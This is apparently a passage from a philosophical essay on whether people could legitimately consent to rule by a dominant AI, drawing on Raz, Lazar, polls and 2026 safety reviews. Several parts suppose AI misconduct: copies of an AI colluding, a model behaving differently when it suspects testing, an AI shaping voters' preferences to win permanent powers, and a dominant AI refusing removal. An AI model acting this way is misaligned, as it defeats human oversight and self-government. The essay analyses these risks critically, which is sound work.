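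Rost considers the objection that his result is circular, since he tests a superhuman AI against theories designed for humans. He answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so they are not rigged. This is fair, but his argument is still circular in another way. He calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the ruler well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so those safeguards fail almost by definition when the gap is radical. His argument can't show how capable an AI would have to be for the safeguards to fail, or whether better tools could keep the gap from becoming radical.

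### Would the same reasoning rule out human experts?

Most voters can't follow a central bank's economic models, and few patients could check a surgeon's work. If comparability required ordinary people to understand the experts who make decisions for them, it would rule out much of modern government.

Rost thinks human experts can rule by consent because the gap between them and the people they govern is limited. Legislators have economists on their staff who can tell whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target. He also says that anyone diligent enough could in principle follow a judge's 200-page opinion, because judges and citizens have the same kind of mind. The point about staff economists is the better explanation. Many people could not master monetary economics in a lifetime, and having the same kind of mind as the bank's governor helps them little. They are protected because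 other economists can understand the governor, have different interests and are free to object in public.

So the reasoning leaves room for trusting human experts, but sets a condition on that trust. Viehoff sets a similar condition without discussing AI. He argues that experts' knowledge can justify a duty to obey them only if people can identify the experts, and what those experts require, more reliably than they could judge the matter themselves. He thinks people can rarely do this in politics, because citizens disagree about whom to believe. Voters may still prefer knowledgeable candidates.

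COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, shows that a system does not have to be very clever to escape this kind of check. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing if they were warned of its limits, but not to let the scores determine the sentence. The company that made COMPAS kept the formula as a trade secret. Later research found that untrained volunteers, given a little information about each defendant, predicted reoffending about as well as the program did.

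If rivalry among experts protects people, rivalry among AIs might too. Rost considers only a single AI and accepts that several with different aims could change his results. But citizens would need reason to believe the AIs were really rivals. If the AIs came to act as one, people would again face a single dominant AI, perhaps without realising it.

### Lazar's advice against inviting them

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) asks three questions about any use of power: what it is for, how those who hold it use it, and who they are. Good aims address only the first question. People subject to power should also be able to understand and challenge decisions and to remove those who persistently misuse power, and those who hold power should have the authority to hold it.

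Lazar illustrates the third question with Covid-19 contact-tracing apps, which needed Google's and Apple's cooperation to work properly on most phones. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not help human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but he objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made that choice.

He applies the same reasoning to AI systems that govern. Even if researchers made them safe and beneficial, he thinks it extremely unlikely that they could have proper authority, because people would no longer be governing themselves and might not be living in a society of equals. He therefore says we should not invite such systems, any more than we should hand power to a "benevolent but capricious human dictator", at least until we solve these problems, which may be impossible. He wants researchers to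 try to prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI instead of trying to make it reliable.

The best reply uses Lazar's own third question. He says authority over an important institution should come from the people it serves. Suppose a country's citizens debated the flood AI for a year, voted to let it order evacuations, and could cancel the arrangement at the next election. They would be governing themselves by appointing it, much as they do when their parliament sets up a central bank. The AI also wouldn't obviously make them less equal to one another, since it would command the prime minister's relatives as well as everyone else's. And it would be unfair to compare the AI to a capricious dictator if it had become much more predictable than any human ruler.

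This reply works for an AI that people can still dismiss. It is much weaker for a dominant one, because citizens who changed their minds could remove it only if it agreed to go. Rome took a similar risk when it gave a dictator full powers for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But as Rost points out, Roman dictators lived among people who could judge them and punish them for staying on. He leaves open the possibility that an AI would accept correction because it saw the value of keeping people's trust.

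### What an agreement could add

Raz did not think consent creates authority. Someone who agrees to do whatever another person says is then subject to that person's will whether they like it or not, rather like someone who has agreed to become a slave. Consent binds people only if there is some other reason to let it bind them, and the only one Raz could find was that obeying would help them do what they already had reason to do. On this view, an AI's authority would depend on how well it governed, whether or not people had voted for it.

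The first half of this is convincing, but the second leaves a gap, because Raz's conditions seem to describe who would rule well, not who may rule. Plenty of people could teach well at a local school without being teachers there. Raz answers that governments have to coordinate large numbers of people, so only a body that many people already follow can have authority over such matters. That answer is awkward for a dominant AI, which could have that power before anyone asked whether it should. If several AIs were about equally capable, people could choose between them by agreement instead of accepting whichever took control first. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues more broadly that Raz's first condition does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

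His second condition also allows agreement to matter. Raz mentions marriage in societies where people must choose their own spouses, and where someone else's choice is unacceptable however good it is. Whether to live under an AI's authority could likewise be a choice that a society must make for itself. An AI that imposed itself would then lack authority even if its results were good, but the same AI might gain authority if it waited for the society to agree.

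An agreement could also reduce how much people had to understand. Patients can consent to surgery without understanding the surgeon's technique, as long as they know the risks and the alternatives. Citizens could likewise appoint an AI for reasons they understood, even if they could not follow its later decisions. They would need information from someone other than the AI, and their consent would have to meet the same five conditions as any other weak party's.

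A patient, however, usually consents to one operation at a time. Raz's comparison with slavery is a good reason to reject a single vote that binds people for ever, and the periodic renewal in Rost's imagined arrangement is an obvious remedy. But a renewal vote is of little use if voters can no longer judge how the AI has done, or can't remove it when they vote against it.

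## What consent to a dominant AI would require

No AI system is dominant today. Companies can still switch off their models, and governments can still overrule the companies. People deciding now whether to accept a dominant AI would therefore be better placed than Rost's imagined voters, who can no longer judge an AI or remove it. But they would have to meet the five conditions of sound consent in advance, and Western Europe's experience suggests that would be hard.

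### Who could agree for humanity?

In Western Europe, parliaments had the best claim to speak for their countries, and their votes bound only those countries. Sweden could stay out of NATO when Norway joined, but nobody could stay out of reach of a dominant AI. If the US Congress voted to accept one, Brazilians and Nigerians would have to live with it too. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, raises a milder version of this problem with digital platforms. People who share their data also reveal things about others who never agreed to share theirs, and he argues that nobody has the authority to accept such burdens on other people's behalf.

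No institution represents humanity as the Norwegian parliament represents Norway. The United Nations General Assembly comes closest, but it gives Tuvalu and India one vote each, and many of its members have governments that nobody freely elected. A worldwide referendum would give voters equal weight, but some governments would control the press and the vote count.

The best-known demand for public consent to advanced AI is the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, released it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists,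 Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Such a system would not have to be dominant, since people might keep control of it, but many of the signatories doubt that people could.

CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories. They range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, but they are self-selected, so their number is weak evidence of what most people think. The statement also does not specify whose support would count or how to measure it.

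Polls are a better guide, at least for the United States. In September 2026, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys with differently worded questions, and all five found more people negative about AI than positive. In a separate poll that September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

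If strong public buy-in means majority support, superintelligence does not have it in the United States. But the polls are easy to overinterpret. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, only 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development of AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, cited this to claim that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but someone who wants AI regulated might still want their country to win the race. The same poll's finding that 64 per cent wanted to wait for scientific agreement on safety is much better support for the statement. None of these questions covered whether people would accept a dominant AI on particular terms, and people who are frightened of one may still agree to it.

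Americans are also a small and unusually worried part of humanity. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Americans also disagree about who should act for them. In a Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 28 per cent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. In Labow's poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

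A more legitimate spokesman would need a mandate from many countries. Governments could sign a treaty that took effect only after countries with a large majority of the world's people had debated and ratified it. The treaty would also need the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Bevin objected for a similar reason when he noticed that the North Atlantic Treaty might come into force without the Americans.

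Even this treaty would not amount to consent from the countries that refused it. It could include a promise that the AI would leave them alone, but they would have to rely on the AI to keep that promise.

### Checking the AI's aims

European governments knew a lot about American intentions. Ministers could read American newspapers, follow arguments in Congress and hear from officials who disagreed with each other. They also missed important things, such as the Pentagon talks of March 1948, which the Americans and British hid from the French. But they had dealt with American governments for generations and could make reasonable guesses about what this one wanted.

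An AI system's aims are harder to discover. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, assessed the danger that its models might have harmful aims their developers did not intend, a problem known as misalignment. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but acknowledged that it might have underestimated the models' hidden abilities and how often they noticed they were being tested. The report includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Claude may well be good at finding mistakes in such a document, but its opinion is poor evidence of whether people can trust Claude.

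METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited abilities could not be a reason for reassurance about a dominant AI, which would by definition be capable of great harm.

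A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published two weeks later and covered the danger that AI might speed up its own development. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but they thought the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. For the November review, METR saw much more private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. That was an improvement, but people asked to accept a dominant AI would need auditors whose findings no developer could suppress.

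Auditors can also learn less from a model's good behaviour if it suspects it is being tested. Such a model is not necessarily deceiving anyone, since it might behave just as well without the suspicion. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied the wider problem in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how growing capabilities might weaken audits, monitoring and the investigation of incidents.

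Consent to a dominant AI cannot reasonably require perfect knowledge of its aims, since no European minister had perfect knowledge of Truman's. Researchers can also put the same AI through thousands of invented situations and examine its internal workings, which Bevin could not do with Marshall. To make consent informed, though, they would need tests that the AI could not distinguish from real use, and ways of finding its aims that did not depend on its own account of them. Nobody yet knows how to do either reliably for a system much more capable than the people testing it.

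### A bearable way to refuse

Lazar holds that consent changes what others may do only if the person had a reasonable alternative. He is answering the argument that people who accept the terms of service authorise technology companies to govern their online lives. They could give up the digital world altogether, but he thinks that is too great a sacrifice to count as a reasonable alternative.

This is too strict as a general rule, as emergency surgery shows. It is more convincing when the stronger party, or its industry, has helped make the consequences of refusing so severe.

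Competition between AI developers would not by itself solve the problem. People who disliked one system could choose another, but that is different from choosing whether to have a dominant AI at all, and competition can make that choice much harder.

Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether to put an AI permanently in charge of their armed forces. Each government rates the possible outcomes out of ten:

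| | The other country refuses | The other country accepts |
|---|---|---|
| This country refuses | 8 | 1 |
| This country accepts | 10 | 4 |

Each government does better by accepting, whatever the other does, because it gets 10 instead of 8 if the other refuses and 4 instead of 1 if the other accepts. So both accept and get 4, although both would have got 8 by refusing. Nobody forced either government, but their acceptance would not show that they preferred to live with AIs in command. Denmark faced a milder version of this in 1949, when Norway chose the Atlantic alliance and so ruled out the Nordic pact that Denmark wanted most.

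A joint agreement could restore the option to refuse, because each country would know that the other had refused too. The prohibition proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence would have this effect if governments could detect cheating, perhaps by inspecting the large data centres where developers train their most capable models.

Refusing would also have to be bearable. Several signatories of the statement argue that people could get new medicines and other benefits from controllable AI systems built for particular problems. If they are right, the world would lose fairly little by refusing a dominant AI. But if only a superintelligence could cure some diseases, the people who had them would go without a cure because others were cautious.

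Competition might also keep any AI from becoming dominant. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a LessWrong essay, argues that a company or government with superintelligence could escape all constraint only if it gained power faster than its rivals could combine against it. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany expanded quickly at first, but when they slowed, their enemies had time to form coalitions. These examples are selective, because Rome eventually defeated its rivals, often one at a time. One reader pointed out that copies of the same AI could probably cooperate much better than rival companies or states, which would help the leader. Competition is therefore a better safeguard if AI develops slowly and the competitors remain independent.

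### Threats and persuasion

The United States did not cause most of the danger from which it protected Western Europe, but AI developers may find it harder to say the same. A company that might argue that people should accept its AI because a rival's AI will otherwise do something terrible would be offering protection from a danger it had helped create by competing in the race. Any single developer can reply that the others would have gone ahead without it, but that excuse is much weaker for the industry as a whole.

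An AI might also get people's agreement without threatening anyone. Imagine a system that writes much of the news, teaches children and answers most voters' questions. Over ten years, people come to trust AI more than elected politicians. A referendum then gives the system permanent powers with 80 per cent of the vote, and it cites the result as its mandate. If the system had produced the preferences behind that vote, the result would mostly record its own influence, and it would fail as consent for the same reason that agreement won by threats does.

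Persuasion can be legitimate, as when Monnet changed Clayton's mind about a customs union by giving him good reasons. The difficulty is telling whether people could have rejected the AI's case if it had been a bad one. To reject a bad case, they would need to hear the opposing arguments from someone the AI had not influenced, and have time to think about them.

There is some evidence that current systems can shift opinions. Lazar cites a 2023 experiment in which writing with the help of an opinionated language model affected people's own views. In Labow's poll, 21 per cent of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the 2026 midterm elections, and 10 per cent to decide how to vote. But the Gallup finding that Gault reports suggests that using AI every day does not by itself make people want more of it. That finding compares wealthy countries with poorer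 ones, which differ in many other ways, and a system trying to win people over might do much better.

Italian voters in 1948 faced heavy American pressure, but they could read an article in *Unità* answering Marshall's threat as well as one in *Tempo* endorsing it. A dominant AI might write both articles. To protect a vote on an AI's powers, a country would have to keep the AI out of the campaign and maintain news organisations that did not depend on it. Researchers could also ask several thousand randomly chosen volunteers to stop using the system for six months, then compare their opinions with those of similar people who had kept using it. If the two groups' opinions differed sharply, the government would have good reason to postpone the vote.

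### Keeping the power to withdraw

People could withdraw consent from a dominant AI only if they could still do without it. Allies have faced the same limit. France could send American troops away in 1966 because it could defend itself without them on its soil, whereas Naxos could not leave the Delian League once Athens had the stronger fleet.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 describing how it wants the model to think and behave. In it, the company warns that some uses of AI would give AI high-stakes power that people could not in practice take back. It calls for extreme caution about such decisions and wants to avoid them for now where possible. It also wants Claude to refuse power it should not have and to cooperate with people authorized to revoke its power. This policy is sensible, but Anthropic can change it, and other developers do not have to follow it.

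Being careful about deliberately granting power to AI would not help much if people lost control without deciding to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes cheaper and better at this work, companies and states that replace people will tend to outcompete those that don't. Governments may then have less reason to listen to their citizens. Losses of influence in one area also worsen losses in others, for instance when companies with hardly any employees lobby a government that gets most of its revenue from them. People could end up unable to change course even though no AI had seized power.

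Suppose a country lets an AI run its electricity grid but keeps 1,000 engineers who could take over. The AI works well, so every year the government saves money by cutting a tenth of the remaining engineers. After ten years about 350 are left, and few of them have ever run the grid themselves. Parliament can still vote to remove the AI, but removing it would now cause blackouts, even though no one ever proposed making its role permanent.

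Critics can reply that voters would notice what was happening and that AI assistants loyal to their users would warn them. This reply is serious because people who still control their government can choose to pay for safeguards. Governments also do not always neglect citizens whose work they need less. Norway remained a democracy after discovering large oil reserves in 1969, although oil wealth has helped rulers elsewhere ignore their people. But Norway already had strong democratic institutions and did not have to compete with countries that had dispensed with voters.

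A government could protect its ability to withdraw consent by making each grant of power to the AI expire unless parliament renewed it. It could also train enough people to take over and have them run the electricity grid without the AI for a week every year. This would cost money and cause some mistakes, so governments would be tempted to stop doing it.

These measures would keep an AI from becoming dominant, but they could not give people a way out if one became dominant anyway. If people could no longer overrule the AI, they could leave only with its permission. France also depended on American restraint in 1966, since the United States was strong enough to keep its troops there by force. So it matters why the Americans chose not to, and whether a dominant AI would have similar reasons.

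### Why American restraint may be a poor guide

One reason is that the United States needed Western Europe's soldiers, bases and industry, and resentful allies would have been much less useful. This need gave even weak governments some leverage, as the French found when they bargained over counterpart funds. An AI might need people at first to run its power stations and make its computer chips. It would need them much less once robots could do that work.

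The United States also had a rival. It wanted Western Europeans to prefer it to the Soviet Union, so it had a reason to treat them better than the Soviets treated Hungary. An AI without a serious rival would not have that reason. Several competing AIs might seek human support, but their rivalry would also bring dangers. The Cold War gave Western Europeans bargaining power, but it also made their countries likely nuclear battlefields.

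The third difference is that Americans and Europeans were both human. They needed the same things to live, felt many of the same fears and could usually understand each other's explanations. American officials grew old and left office, and their opponents in Congress and the press investigated them. Thousands of copies of one AI might stay in charge indefinitely, and perhaps none would have a reason to expose the others.

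In one respect, people may have more influence over a dominant AI than Europeans had over the United States, because developers can shape an AI's aims before it has much power. If they built one that really valued people's freedom to choose, it would let people withdraw their consent even when it did not need them. That would be a better guarantee than American self-interest, which did not stop Trump from pressing a claim to an ally's territory in 2026. But people would need good evidence that the developers had succeeded in building such an AI, and METR's reviewers did not find enough even for the much weaker models of 2026.

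### Agreeing early and in stages

People could consent to an AI's leadership before it becomes dominant, while they can still refuse, and set limits on what it may do. Norway did something similar in 1949, when it secured American acceptance of its ban on foreign bases in peacetime before joining NATO.

An AI that forecasts floods might only publish advice at first. If its forecasts proved reliable for five years, a country could let it order evacuations in one river valley, and later in others. Voters in the next valley could look at the results and refuse. At each stage, voters would have real information and a bearable alternative, which is more than the French and Italian governments had in 1947.

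Every major new version of a dominant AI should need fresh approval, because approval of one system does not extend to its successor. A country might accept an AI in 2027 and find in 2030 that the company had replaced it with a far more capable model under the same name. Lazar argues that authorising someone to exercise power in secret is like consenting to something without knowing what it is. The same objection applies to a system that has changed beyond recognition.

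The early stages can also leave people unable to refuse the later ones, as happened with the engineers. To prevent this, people could demand proof before each new stage that they could still reverse the last one. For example, the country would have to show that it could run its grid for a week without the AI before giving the AI any further powers.

Staged consent of this kind could be sound for a very capable AI, but it could never authorise a dominant one, because a country could continue only by passing the test, which would show that it could still overrule the AI.

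A permanent grant of power would bind people who voted against it and children not yet born, as well as those who agreed to give up the right to withdraw. Some people might argue that they should be free to give up that right, just as patients are free to agree to irreversible operations, but a patient's decision affects mainly the patient. Locke's argument that a father cannot bind his son applies with particular force to an agreement that the son could never undo.

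Refusing also harms people, including those who might die of diseases that the AI could have cured. But a later generation could reverse a refusal but not a permanent grant, which is a strong reason to wait. The case for waiting would be weaker if a reckless government were about to build its own dominant AI. Accepting a safer one might then be reasonable, just as it was reasonable for the *Medina*'s captain to agree to pay £4,000, though this would not show that the terms were fair.

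### Rules written in public

Consent in stages needs written terms, and at present companies mostly write their own. Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that even when a company publishes good principles, people cannot see why a model reached a particular decision, and the principles do not come from any political community. Under his proposal, citizens would help draft a constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would then have to use it to train every frontier (most advanced) model operating in that jurisdiction.

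In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri adds ways to keep such rules current. Officials would publish the reasons for each rule and a record of every change, review the rules on a fixed schedule, and respond to petitions for amendments.

A small trial suggests that the drafting is feasible. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. But Anthropic chose to run the exercise and could have ignored the result, so the participants were more like advisers than legislators.

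Public drafting would help most with the first two conditions. A country's citizens would have a better claim to have written the rules, and they would know what the rules were meant to achieve. They would still need a way to check that a model followed them. Abiri calls his proposal a thought experiment and assumes that training a model on a constitution works as its developers claim. He also doubts that one set of rules could win recognition everywhere, and suggests adding local rules to a common base. That may suit a chatbot, which can behave differently in France and Japan. But a dominant AI that controlled a shared resource, such as the world's fish stocks, would have to decide whose rules to follow when they conflicted.

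Published rules can also make people more willing to accept power they never agreed to. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites a survey experiment in China in which respondents saw policies as more legitimate when the government followed formal legal rules, even when the policy was online censorship. Widespread acceptance of an AI's constitution would therefore be weak evidence of consent unless people could change it.

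Public rules are most useful before an AI becomes dominant, while a court can still fine its developer and a regulator can still order the AI off the market. After that, even a rule requiring the AI to step down if it lost a vote would work only if the AI chose to obey.
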